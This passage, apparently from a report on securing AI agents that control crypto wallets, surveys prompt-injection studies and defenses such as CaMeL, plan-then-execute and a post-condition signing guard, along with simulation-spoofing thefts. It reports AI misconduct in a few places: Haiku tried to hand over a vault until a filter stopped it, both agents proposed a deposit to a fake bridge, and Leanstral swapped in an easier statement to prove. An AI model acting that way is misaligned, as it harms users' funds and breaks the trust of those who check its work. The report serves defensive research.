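Louck and colleagues also built a defense that compares the signed cart with the listing the agent saw and prevents the agent from looking up other customers' accounts. It blocked the forged carts and lookups without false alarms. But it accepted all 68 carts that resulted from false facts, because each contained a real product at its listed price. A further rule, which requires the user's approval for anything more expensive than the cheapest match, flagged all 68. It also interrupted the 16 of 24 legitimate requests for a premium product that didn't state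 a budget.

### Open-weight models compared with closed ones

Locally run agents generally use open-weight models, so the resistance of these models to prompt injection matters more here than that of the best closed models. Three studies from 2026 allow a comparison.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user in its reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models.

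*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid 56 kinds of attack in the files and program output that agents encountered during 40 computing tasks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on models that produce compliance documents. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against some of the models.

| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks, Dziemian and colleagues | Kimi K2 with reasoning 30%, Qwen3 VL 235B 53% | Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 16%, Nova 1 Premier 51% |
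| Computing tasks, Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B 10.4%, Gemma 3 27B 13.8%, Qwen2.5-32B 25.7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 8.4%, GPT-5.4 12.6%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 41.9% |
| Compliance documents, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Mistral-7B 83.8%, Llama 3.1 8B 85.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 89.7% | Claude Sonnet 5 10.7%, GPT-4o 55.8% |

The best closed models resist hostile inputs much better than the open ones in two of the tests, but openness explains little of the difference. In the computing tasks, the seven open models averaged 20.2% and the twelve closed ones 19.2%, because the closed group included cheap and old models. The open models in the compliance test are small and date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Louck and colleagues found the reverse for stolen payment details, where attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the open-weight Gemma 4 and 95% of the time against Google's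 closed Flash-Lite line.

A user should therefore look for results on the exact model, preferably in the same agent program. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had worked in their own program and replayed them in two commercial coding agents with more structured tools, where only 22% worked again. The table has no results for Qwen3.8-27B, the laptop-sized model that did well on the NFT tasks.

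The competition also suggests that attackers who practice on the hardest targets will do well against local models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Participants could see the full conversation before writing an attack, which a thief usually can't, so real attempts would probably succeed less often. But a thief can make many attempts. If each independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is 39%.

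### Training, warnings and filters

Developers can train a model to resist injection. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes models trained not to follow instructions in text enclosed by special markers. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, which fits on many laptops, on blockchain requests that included false memories. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed 87.1% of its tasks without an attack. The result is promising for local use, but the test covered only 31 single-step tasks, and its attacks were probably similar to the training examples.

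A simpler defense is to add a warning to the agent's instructions. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with five models on a set of tasks where attacks worked especially well, and the average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. For Qwen3-4B, it fell to 1.4%. With the warning, Gemma 3 12B's task completion fell by 16.9 percentage points, while some other models completed more tasks than before.

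A filter is a separate model that screens text for attacks before the agent reads it. Two filters, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, only reduced the attack success rate to about 44% in the same test. They were designed for conversations and often missed attacks hidden in files and program output.

All these tests used fixed attacks, written in advance. A thief can see which attacks fail and revise them, and most defenses do much worse against such adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defenses on Qwen3-4B. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive one 41.8%. Some defenses that had looked excellent against fixed attacks failed up to half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attack success rates above 95% against two popular methods, one that marks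 which text to trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues got past each of the eight defenses they tested more than half the time.

Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. *Agent Swarms* used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack a range of models. Gemini 4 Argon itself was the most resistant, withstanding 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the full budget. Someone attacking a downloaded model can query it as often as they like, limited only by the cost of electricity.

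*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to keep a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed, but a program that checked the model's answers before the user saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result supports leaving the final decision to ordinary code outside the model, although code can recognize a known secret much more easily than a bad trade.

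### Fixing the actions before reading anything

Agent designers can also accept that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and limit the harm that can follow. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger harmful actions.

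The action selector is the simplest of their designs. The model reads only the user's request, picks one of a fixed set of actions, and never receives the results. A swap built from typed fields can work this way, because ordinary code looks up the addresses and prices. No web page or token name reaches the model, so outside text cannot influence it unless the user pastes some into the request. This is the best protection available for routine payments and swaps.

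Some requests need outside information that no form provides, such as a request to swap 1,000 USDC for ETH using the price on a certain market website. For these, *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends plan-then-execute, in which the agent writes its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted.

1. The model sees only the request and the list of tools. It plans to read the price, approve the router for 1,000 USDC, swap with a tolerance of half a percent, send the ETH to the user's own address and check the receipt.
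2. The agent program locks the plan, so nobody can add a step or change the amount, the router or the recipient.
3. The program fetches the page, and the model reads the price from it.
4. The program calculates the minimum output from that price and submits the two transactions to the guard.

Hostile text on the page cannot add a transfer to a thief, because the plan fixes the actions and doesn't include one. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still change the information that goes into those actions. For example, the text can cause the model to report that ETH costs $25,000. The program then sets the minimum at 0.0398 ETH, which exposes the user to the same loss as a misplaced decimal.

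*The Same Zero* (2026) tested a cruder version, in which the agent chooses its tools in advance and the program disables the rest. The test used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. None of the 576 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 25% of the user's tasks, compared with 86.6% with no defense. A plan that also fixes values would probably protect more, but it would be even less able to adapt to unexpected events.

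### The swap through CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, also tracks where each piece of information came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced it, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it works. CaMeL would handle the same swap as follows.

1. A planner model, which sees only trusted text, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the price, calculates the minimum output, approves the router and makes the swap.
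2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the web page.
3. A second model, the reader, extracts the price. It has no tools and must return a number. The planner never sees the page or the answer.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it. The 1,000 USDC comes from the user. The price comes from a web page, and the minimum gets the same label because the program calculates it from the price.
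5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. A typical rule for payments is that neither the recipient nor the amount may depend on untrusted text.

The swap satisfies that rule because the amount comes from the user and the ETH goes to the user's own address. Without a rule for the minimum output, the false price of $25,000 would get through here too. If the policy also covers the minimum, the interpreter blocks the swap. But every price comes from outside the wallet, so a rule against all outside prices would block every swap. A wallet could label a price as trusted if a light client has proved it and it comes from an approved contract, such as a price oracle. This would allow the ordinary swap but still block one based on a web page's price.

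A policy protects only the fields it lists. *The Same Zero* describes a gap in its own defense, which checked fields called "recipient" and "to" but not the "recipients", "cc" and "bcc" fields in AgentDojo's email tool. Typed forms make such gaps easier to avoid because the wallet's programmers know every field in advance.

In other researchers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped almost every attack but completed few of the ordinary tasks.

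| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *Kairos* (2026) | 0.4% | About 40% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 49 of 97 (51%) |

*SecureClaw*'s own design completed 59 of the 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed only six of the 16 banking tasks, which most resemble what a wallet does. It blocked at least six others for breaking its policy, even though nobody had attacked the agent.

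Louck and colleagues, citing the original paper, say CaMeL reduces task completion by only several percentage points. The test setup may explain part of the difference. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planner has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output format. AgentDojo doesn't normally provide these descriptions, and the original researchers had added them. Wallet tools have an advantage because contracts usually specify what type of value each function returns. CaMeL may therefore do better on swaps than on general office tasks, but these results don't test that.

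The design also takes more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it for agents that operate a computer through its screen and measured 1.88 times the token use of an unprotected agent. The same local model can serve as both planner and reader in separate sessions, so the design mainly adds running time.

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it can miss a plan whose steps are harmless individually but wrong together. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it runs. In a simulated security office, this check caught all seven unsafe plans, including one that took a drastic step without the required approval, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result overstates the general difference. For a wallet, such a check could reject a program that grants an allowance but never makes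 the swap.

Unfamiliar applications are harder to handle this way because the planner may need to read the documentation before it knows which functions to call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, and an attack succeeded when the policies were switched off. Switching them on blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

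### When the agent has to believe the document

When a user says, "Pay the attached invoice," the recipient and the amount both have to come from the invoice. If a thief has replaced the supplier's address, the payment can go to the thief even though the reader extracts the address correctly and the planner does exactly what the user asked. A filter that looks for hidden instructions won't catch this, because the document contains none. A CaMeL policy strict enough to block the payment would also block every legitimate invoice, and a looser policy would let the payment through.

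*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind. CaMeL's designers consider it outside the threats they set out to stop. Three other systems that track information flow ran into similar cases. Tracking can establish that an address came from the invoice, but someone still has to decide whether the invoice is genuine.

That decision needs evidence from outside the document. If the user has paid the supplier before, the guard can compare the address with the one in the address book and stop the payment if they differ. If the user recorded an order for 500 USDC, ordinary code can check the amount. A new supplier's first invoice has no earlier payment to compare it with, so the user should confirm the address with the supplier, using a phone number or website that did not come from the invoice.

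## Checking what a transaction will do

The guard still has to check every transaction the model proposes, whatever the user confirms by phone. It doesn't have to distinguish whether the model made an arithmetic mistake or followed instructions from a hostile web page, because the resulting transaction does the same harm. Ordinary software can run several kinds of check, of which the simplest only decodes the calldata and the strongest makes the chain revert the transaction if its outcome is bad.

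### Decoding and allowlists

Decoding turns calldata back into a readable call. The guard looks up the four-byte function code in the contract's published list of functions and splits the remaining bytes into named values. For the swap of 1,000 USDC, it would recover the function swapExactTokensForETH and its five values. Fixed rules can then catch a minimum output of zero, an unfamiliar recipient or an unlimited allowance.

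But whoever writes a contract chooses the names of its functions. *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (2024) describes scam contracts with functions called SecurityUpdate and ConnectWallet, which sound like routine maintenance. SecurityUpdate accepts any ETH the victim attaches, and only the contract's owner can withdraw it. The Bybit thieves reused the function code of an ordinary token transfer, so a decoder would have described their transaction as a transfer of zero tokens.

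An allowlist is stricter because the guard permits only listed contracts, functions and recipients, and lets only listed addresses receive an allowance. It would refuse a call to SecurityUpdate because that contract is not on the list. An allowlist also works well against look-alike addresses. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted 1,635 people who sent money to such addresses in the year to 31 July 2026. They lost at least $76.1 million, or about $46,600 each on average. The guard would have refused those payments unless the user had added the look-alike address to the list.

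An allowlist blocks every new application, including honest ones, but permits almost any action on a listed one. A transaction that sells 1,000 USDC for almost nothing still passes if it calls an allowed function on a listed router. An allowlist also doesn't detect when a listed contract's owners have replaced its code, unless the guard checks for that separately.

### What a simulation shows

To check a transaction's result, the guard compares the wallet's balances before and after a simulation. For the example swap, in a large pool with a 0.3% fee, the comparison would show 1,000 USDC less and 0.3988 ETH more. For SecurityUpdate, it would show less ETH and nothing in return.

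A simulation can also run several transactions in a row. *Why Trick Me* (2023) investigates honeypots, tokens that people can buy but cannot sell. Its simulator reads a buyer's balance, sells the token and reads the balance again. Another version buys the token first. Before buying an unfamiliar token, an agent should simulate the purchase and a sale together, because simulating the purchase alone would show the right number of tokens arriving but would not reveal that they cannot be sold.

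The guard should measure balances rather than rely on event logs, because a contract can log a transfer that never happened. *Phantom Events* (2025) describes a theft of $1.04 million on 9 February 2024. The victim had paid someone in USDT, another token that tracks the dollar. The attacker's counterfeit USDT contract then logged a payment from the victim to an address resembling the recipient's. Wallets and block explorers displayed this as a real transfer, and the victim later sent real USDT to that address.

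Some contracts can detect that they are running in a simulation. A contract can read facts about the current block, such as the address of whoever assembled it, and a simulator has to fill these in. *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions*, by the wallet company Zengo, reports that many simulators used a constant such as the all-zero address. Zengo built a contract that paid out only when it read that constant. In a demonstration with Coinbase's wallet, the preview showed the user receiving about $30 of ETH for about 10 cents of another currency. When the transaction ran on the chain, the contract kept the 10 cents and paid nothing.

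Zengo found that nearly every product it examined was vulnerable to some version of this trick, and most of the vendors have since fixed it by filling in realistic values. A wallet that runs its own simulations also needs to use realistic values. Even then, nobody knows in advance exactly which block will include the transaction. A contract written to act harmlessly in half of all blocks would pass about half of all simulations.

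The preview must also be judged, which software can do with a value policy. The policy multiplies each balance change by the asset's price and refuses the transaction if the wallet loses too much overall. This catches a fake exchange even if no blocklist includes it, and still lets the user try an honest exchange that hasn't been added to an allowlist. The policy does not cover signed messages such as permits, which never run as transactions from the user's wallet.

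### When the chain changes after the check

All of these checks describe the chain when they are run, but the transaction runs later, and other transactions may have changed the chain's state by then. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this state drift. Suppose a hostile page has persuaded the agent to set the swap's minimum output to zero. The simulation still shows the user receiving 0.3988 ETH, but a trader who sees the pending swap can buy ahead of it in a sandwich attack, leaving the user with perhaps 0.36 ETH.

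An upgradeable contract allows a different attack. After the simulation but before the real swap, the contract's administrator can replace the exchange's legitimate code with a version that takes the 1,000 USDC and pays nothing.

Tokens can change too. Some deduct a fee from every transfer, and their owners can raise it. If a user sells $1,000 worth of such a token and the owner raises the fee from 1% to 90% after the simulation, the pool receives only a tenth of the tokens and pays about 0.04 ETH.

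A sensible minimum output would protect against the trader and the raised fee, but not against the upgrade, because the exchange's own code normally enforces the minimum and the new code can ignore it.

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* documents a theft of 143.45 ETH (about $461,000) that exploited this gap. A phishing site offered the victim a free payment, and the wallet's simulation showed a tiny amount of ETH arriving. The thieves then changed the contract's stored data. About 30 seconds later, the victim signed the transaction, which emptied the wallet.

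Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets repeat the simulation before critical steps, show which block it used and warn the user when the result is old. A fresh simulation at the moment of signing would probably have exposed this theft, because the thieves had already changed the contract. It would not stop a thief who changes the contract only after the signed transaction appears in the mempool.

### Post-conditions and the loss rule

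Proof-Gated Signing closes this gap with post-conditions, requirements that the chain checks after the transaction's calls have run. If one fails, the chain cancels the whole transaction and the sender loses only the gas fee. An ordinary account can't do this, so the user's assets must be in a smart-contract wallet. The guard holds the key that can instruct this wallet.

Ghosh assumes that an attacker can make the agent propose any transaction at all. The attacker can also trade ahead of it, upgrade contracts, change token fees, and read the post-conditions while the transaction is pending. In return, the design takes five things on trust:

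- The guard's code works, and the agent has no other way to use the key.
- The wallet contract carries out its checks correctly.
- The token contracts that the guard tracks report balances truthfully.
- The true price of each tracked asset is within a stated band around the guard's price.
- The policy describes what the owner wants.

The central rule of the policy limits loss. For each asset *a*, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance, pₐ the price, and πₐ the amount paid to approved recipients. The rule is

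L ≤ *s*V + *f*, where

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ and V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ.

V is the value that leaves the wallet, excluding approved payments. L is the part of V that does not come back as another asset. The user chooses *s*, the share of V that a transaction may lose, and *f*, a fixed dollar allowance for small trades. A payment of 500 USDC to a friend on the approved list has V = 0 and L = 0, so it passes if it is within the separate cap for that recipient.

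The losses so far plus the possible loss from the next transaction may not exceed the session budget W, which Ghosh sets at $5,000.

The guard also lets money go to an ordinary account only if the account is on the approved list. When the transaction ends, no untrusted contract may still have an allowance, and the wallet must still own any contracts it owned before. The guard also blocks transfers of tokens it has no price for.

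### The swap through Proof-Gated Signing

Ghosh's experiments used *s* = 3%, *f* = $25, a price band of 0.5% on either side and a tolerance of 1% for incoming amounts. With these settings, the 1,000 USDC swap would go as follows.

1. The guard runs the approval and the swap together on a local copy of the chain. The wallet loses 1,000 USDC and gains 0.3988 ETH. The router uses up its allowance, so none is left over.
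2. The guard asks a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of formulas, to find prices within the band that would break the loss rule. The worst case is USDC at $1.005 and ETH at $2,487.50. The loss would then be $1,005 − $992, or about $13. The rule allows 3% of $1,005 plus $25, or about $55, so the solver finds no violation.
3. The guard sets the post-conditions. The wallet may lose at most 1,000 USDC, and it must gain at least 99% of 0.3988 ETH, which is 0.3948 ETH. No other tracked balance may fall.
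4. The solver searches again, this time through every outcome that the post-conditions permit. In the worst one, the user receives 0.3948 ETH worth $982 and loses about $23, still well below $55. If this check had failed, the guard would have tried again with no tolerance and then refused.
5. The guard signs a call to a function of the wallet contract named executeChecked. It records the balances, runs the approval and the swap, reads the balances again and cancels everything if a post-condition fails.

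A fake pool that quotes an accurate price but pays only 1% of it would deliver about 0.004 ETH, worth $10. The loss of roughly $990 is far above the limit, so the guard rejects the swap in step 2 and the user pays no gas. The rejection includes the prices that break the rule, so the agent or the user can inspect them.

A lower *f* would suit an ordinary user better. If a contract gives nothing back, L equals V, and the rule lets the contract take about $25 each time. That was a trivial sum for Ghosh's test wallet, which held about $1.85 million. Reducing *f* to $1 would lower the limit for the example swap to about $31, still above the worst case of $23. If *s* were also reduced to 1%, the limit would fall to $11 and the guard would refuse even a normal swap, because uncertainty about the two prices adds $10 to the worst case, on top of a real cost of about $3.

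The router's minimum of 0.398 ETH is higher than the post-condition's 0.3948 ETH, so the router would normally stop a bad trade first. The post-condition matters when the agent has set the router's minimum wrongly. If the agent misplaced the decimal point and wrote 0.0398 ETH, the wallet would still cancel any swap that paid less than 0.3948 ETH.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ghosh proves that if the solver has approved the post-conditions and executeChecked finishes, the actual result satisfies the loss rule at every price in the band. Under the same conditions, approved recipients have received at least the amounts credited to them, the allowances the guard checked are within their limits, and the wallet's own contracts still have the same owner. These guarantees hold regardless of what happened on the chain between the check and the execution.

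The proof is short. The balance checks and the calls are part of one transaction, so nobody can change the chain between them. If the transaction finishes, each balance has changed by at least the minimum in the post-conditions. A larger balance can only reduce the loss, which the solver has already shown is acceptable at the minimum. For this policy, a few lines of code could test the extreme prices and outcomes without a solver. Ghosh uses one mainly so that users can add more complicated rules later.

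The theorem also helps someone who doesn't trust an RPC server, because a false simulation has much the same effect as a true simulation followed by a change on the chain. If the server falsely reports a better result for a swap, the solver derives a minimum from that result, and the real swap fails if it can't meet the minimum. The guard still needs accurate prices, and accurate data for any rule it checks only in the simulation.

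Some rules depend on the simulation alone. The guard can't set a limit for an allowance it didn't detect, or enforce the recipient rule when a contract forwards ETH internally. The theorem doesn't cover NFTs, permits or other signed messages. It also gives no protection if a tracked token reports false balances, the price is outside the band or the policy is badly chosen. An approved transaction may still lose money within the rule, so an attacker who reads the post-conditions can try to take everything they allow. In the example, the 1% tolerance is worth about $10.

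Attackers can also make transactions fail, which wastes gas and keeps the agent from finishing its task. They can't use this to take more than the policy permits.

### The 260 scripted tests

Ghosh tested the design in a small simulated market with honest exchange pools, fake ones, a vault and a token whose owner could raise its fee. The tests covered 14 kinds of attack and 12 kinds of harmless activity, with ten variants of each. A case counted as harmful if, with no defense in place, an attacker gained more than $1, someone destroyed more than $1 of funds, or the vault changed owners. This definition doesn't refer to the policy, so a defense couldn't score well just by following its own rules.

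The table shows how many attacks ended without harm. A bridge, in one of the rows, is a service that moves assets between blockchains.

| Attack and number of cases | Allowlist | Simulation with value policy | Proof-Gated Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a thief or look-alike, or a small transfer hidden in a swap (30) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Allowance that a thief uses (20) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fake pool or fake bridge (20) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
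| Transfer of the vault to a thief (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trade made ahead of the user's (20) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Contract upgrade (10) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Raised token fee (20) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Slow drain through many small losses (10) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| **Harmful cases prevented (140)** | 71.4% | 57.9% | 93.6% |
| **Harmless cases allowed (120)** | 83.3% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| **Attackers' total gain** | $558,000 | $855,000 | $42,000 |

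With no defense, the attackers gained $12.18 million. Simulation with the value policy stopped every attack whose harm was visible in advance, but missed all 50 that depended on state drift. Post-conditions stopped those 50. In 40 cases, the chain canceled the transaction. In the other ten, a trader read the post-conditions in the mempool but could not find a profitable trade that satisfied them. The same trader took between $13,300 and $32,300 per case from an unprotected wallet.

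That last result depends on the size of the pools and trades. An attacker in a different market might profit from the tolerance, so a user should treat it as a security setting and not raise it just to make more swaps succeed.

The allowlist stopped the upgrade attacks and the slow drains only because they used unlisted contracts. It would have allowed the same attacks by the owner of a listed exchange. It beat simulation overall because most of the attacks used unlisted contracts.

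Together, the allowlist and Proof-Gated Signing would have stopped all 140 attacks, but they would also have refused 20 of the 120 harmless cases. All 20 were either swaps at an honest pool that the allowlist did not include or large swaps that it did not recognize. Someone who uses the same few applications might accept these refusals. A user who often tries new ones might keep the allowlist for recipients and allowances and rely on the loss rule for trades.

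The wallet must also check what recipients get. In one type of raised-fee attack, the agent pays a supplier in a token with no transfer fee, and the token's owner raises the fee to between 30% and 90% before the payment goes through. The wallet's balance falls by exactly the expected amount, so the balance check passes, but the owner takes that share of the payment. When Ghosh removed the recipient check, all ten attacks of this type succeeded and the overall prevention rate fell to 86.4%.

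### Harmless transactions and costs

Proof-Gated Signing refused three harmless transactions, all swaps of roughly $100,000 to $117,000 in a small pool. They would have cost 2.2% to 2.6%, below the 3% limit, but uncertainty about prices pushed the worst case above it. The user could raise the limit to allow such trades, but that would also allow larger thefts.

The budget is more likely to block harmless transactions over a long session, because ordinary fees count as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. Four other refusals were for expensive swaps, and the remaining four were for withdrawals that would have failed anyway.

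In that test, simulated traders brought the pools back to the market price after each transaction. Without them, the pools' prices moved away from the guard's fixed prices, and only 155 transactions passed. A real guard would therefore need frequent price updates. If its price for ETH were 3% out of date, it might reject legitimate swaps or accept bad ones.

The checks added a median of 41,100 units of gas to the 89,900 used by an unprotected transaction. This is a 46% increase, but the added amount stays roughly the same for larger transactions. At $2,500 per ETH, the extra gas costs about 10 cents if each unit is priced at a billionth of an ETH. At 30 times that gas price, it costs about $3, as much as the pool's fee on the example swap. The guard usually decided in less than a fifth of a second, a short delay compared with the time a local model takes to plan a trade.

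### Losses that stay within the rule

The slow drains used a pool that paid 98.5% of a fair price. Including the normal fee and the trade's effect on the price, each swap lost about 1.8%, below the 3% limit. A misled agent made 20 to 30 of these swaps in a row. No check of a single transaction can stop this without also refusing legitimate trades that cost as much.

Without the session budget, the attacker gained $5,700 to $10,800 per case. The budget reduced this to $4,530 to $4,760 in nine cases, close to the $5,000 limit. In the tenth, the first swap was rejected because it lost too much. Ghosh counts the nine cases as failures, which is why the prevention rate is 93.6%.

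A $5,000 budget would not protect someone whose wallet holds $5,000. With a $50 budget, the same pool could take about $18 from each 1,000 USDC swap, and the guard would refuse the third. But that budget would also block honest use after about a dozen swaps of that size, if each used $3 of it. The budget should cover a fixed period, such as a day, and only the user should be able to reset it. If it reset whenever the agent restarted, an attacker could crash the agent and start again with a full budget.

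### Twenty episodes with live agents

The scripted tests assume that the agent has already proposed something harmful. Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which a language model operated the wallet. Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model each attempted the same ten tasks. Six tasks contained hostile text, such as an invoice with a look-alike address or documentation that recommended a fake bridge.

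Both models ignored the false invoice and an advertisement for a fake pool. When a price tool's output included an instruction to pay an extra fee, Opus made the swap without paying it and Haiku abandoned the task. Opus also refused a fake token giveaway and a request to hand over the vault. By its own account, Haiku tried to comply with both, but a safety filter in the agent program blocked it before a proposal reached the guard.

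Both models proposed a deposit to the fake bridge. The call looked normal because people use bridges by depositing money. The guard rejected it because value would have left the wallet with nothing coming back. It would reject a real bridge for the same reason, since the user's assets arrive on a different blockchain. The owner therefore has to approve honest bridges individually, and the protection depends on the owner not approving a fake one.

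Haiku also proposed two swaps without the necessary allowance. The guard refused both because they failed in simulation, and it passed all the other proposals in tasks without hostile text.

Twenty episodes are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed. Neither model was local, and Ghosh told both that they were working on a research chain, which may have made them more careful. The results do suggest that the guard is most useful against attacks that look like ordinary business, because those will remain as models get better at ignoring suspicious instructions.

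### Who designed the tests

Ghosh designed both the system and the attacks, so 93.6% is not an estimate of the share of real thefts it would prevent. The score depends on the mix of attacks, and would have been far lower if half of the cases had been slow drains. The results for each kind of attack are more informative because they show which checks stop which attacks. The pools were also simpler than many real ones. Nobody has yet measured how often the chain changes enough between simulation and execution to harm a real transaction.

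An independent audit of the first draft recalculated the results and compared the code with the theorem. It found that the guard had valued each payment at the amount in the calldata, even when a token fee left the recipient with less. An attacker could therefore have taken part of a payment without the guard counting it as a loss. The audit also found that Ghosh had blamed state drift for every simulation failure, although the slow drains defeated simulation too, and that none of the drift attacks adapted to the defense. Ghosh corrected the code and the claims, then added the payment attack and the trader who reads the post-conditions.

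Repeating all 1,300 runs gave identical results. This shows that the software behaves consistently, but a test by people who had not seen the guard would be much stronger evidence.

### What formal verification adds

A post-condition protects one transaction from a contract's bad behavior. Formal verification is an attempt to prove beforehand that a program behaves correctly for every possible input. Someone writes the desired property as a mathematical statement, such as "no swap pays less than the minimum its caller set", and a proof that the code satisfies it. A proof checker, which is an ordinary program, then checks each step of the proof.

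Buterin's *A shallow dive into formal verification* (May 2026) argues that AI has made formal verification practical for many more programs. People rarely used it because the proofs were tedious to write, but a language model can now work on one for hours without supervision. Users don't have to trust the model, because the proof checker rejects faulty proofs. They only have to check that the model proved the right statement. Buterin says Leanstral, an open model he runs on his laptop at about 15 tokens per second, once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one.

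He thinks the method works best when the goal is much simpler than the program. One project he cites aims to prove that a fast version of the software that runs Ethereum contracts always gives the same results as a slower, readable version. If a wallet simulated transactions with such software, a bug would be less likely to make its results differ from the chain's. Other projects add proofs to the languages used to write contracts.

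A verified exchange contract would still accept a swap with a minimum output of zero or a thief as the recipient, because both are valid instructions. The proof covers only the contract, so the guard checks how the agent uses it. The guard should also check that the contract still has the code that was verified, because an upgrade can make the proof irrelevant.

Verified programs also fail in practice. Buterin describes errors that researchers found in 2011 in CompCert, a verified program that translates C code into machine instructions. CompCert could write a number too large for its space in an instruction. Its proof relied on a description of the processor that set no limit on such numbers and left another tool to catch them. In November 2025, a researcher reported that a partly verified cryptographic library produced different signatures from the same input on different computers. The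 fault was in an unverified part of the library.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, and cites one project for which Claude wrote a billion lines for the proof checker Rocq. But he warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and the label alone gives him little confidence that a system is correct.

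Buterin explains that a proof can only show that a program matches a written statement, not that it does what people actually want. He recommends expressing the same intention in several independent ways and checking that they agree. A wallet can do this with the user's typed request, the swap's minimum output and the loss rule. Each limits the result separately, so a mistake in one may show up as a conflict with another.

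He also expects secure systems to have a small, carefully verified core that controls less reliable software in sandboxes. In a local wallet, the guard and the wallet contract would be that core, and the model would run in a sandbox. Ghosh's guard is only about 300 lines of code, plus the solver and other libraries, so verifying it looks feasible. Verification would catch code that departs from its rules, but it would not have caught the payment error in the first draft, where the rule itself credited the wrong amount.

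## Limiting permissions that outlast a transaction

Post-conditions check the wallet's balances at the end of a single transaction, so they can miss signatures that move no money at the time but let someone else move it later.

The USDC contract keeps a table of allowances as well as a table of balances. When a user approves an exchange's router to spend 1,000 USDC, the contract writes 1,000,000,000 in the allowance table and leaves the balances alone, so a simulation correctly shows no change in balances. The spender, here the router, can later call a function named transferFrom to send the user's tokens to any address.

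A permit is even easier to overlook because it is a message, not a transaction. Lundfall (2020) designed permits in *ERC-2612* so that people could grant allowances without holding ETH for gas. The user signs a message specifying the spender, the amount, a deadline and a sequence number. Anyone can submit it to the token contract, which then records the allowance, but the permit does not appear on the chain until someone does.

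### What each kind of signature allows

Several other formats let a user authorize a payment that someone else submits. With Permit2, a shared contract from Uniswap, the user approves the contract once for each token, then signs messages that authorize particular spenders. Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer* describes a reusable permission whose expiration is separate from the deadline for submitting the signature. Uniswap's *Signature Transfer* describes a permission that works only once.

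Ethereum's ERC-3009 standard defines a signed transfer with a fixed recipient, amount, start time and end time. A delegation is much broader. *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a smart-contract account authorizing another account, the delegate, to act for it through a contract called a delegation manager. According to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, a delegation without added rules gives unlimited authority.

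| What the user signs | Who chooses the recipient | How much can move | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | The user | The signed amount, once | Normally at once. If someone holds the signed transaction back, until the account uses that nonce |
| Approval | The spender | Up to the allowance, in one or more transfers | Until the user changes the allowance |
| Permit | The spender | Up to the allowance, in one or more transfers | Until the user changes the allowance. The deadline only limits when someone can submit the permit |
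| Permit2 allowance | The spender | Up to the allowance, in one or more transfers | The signed expiration |
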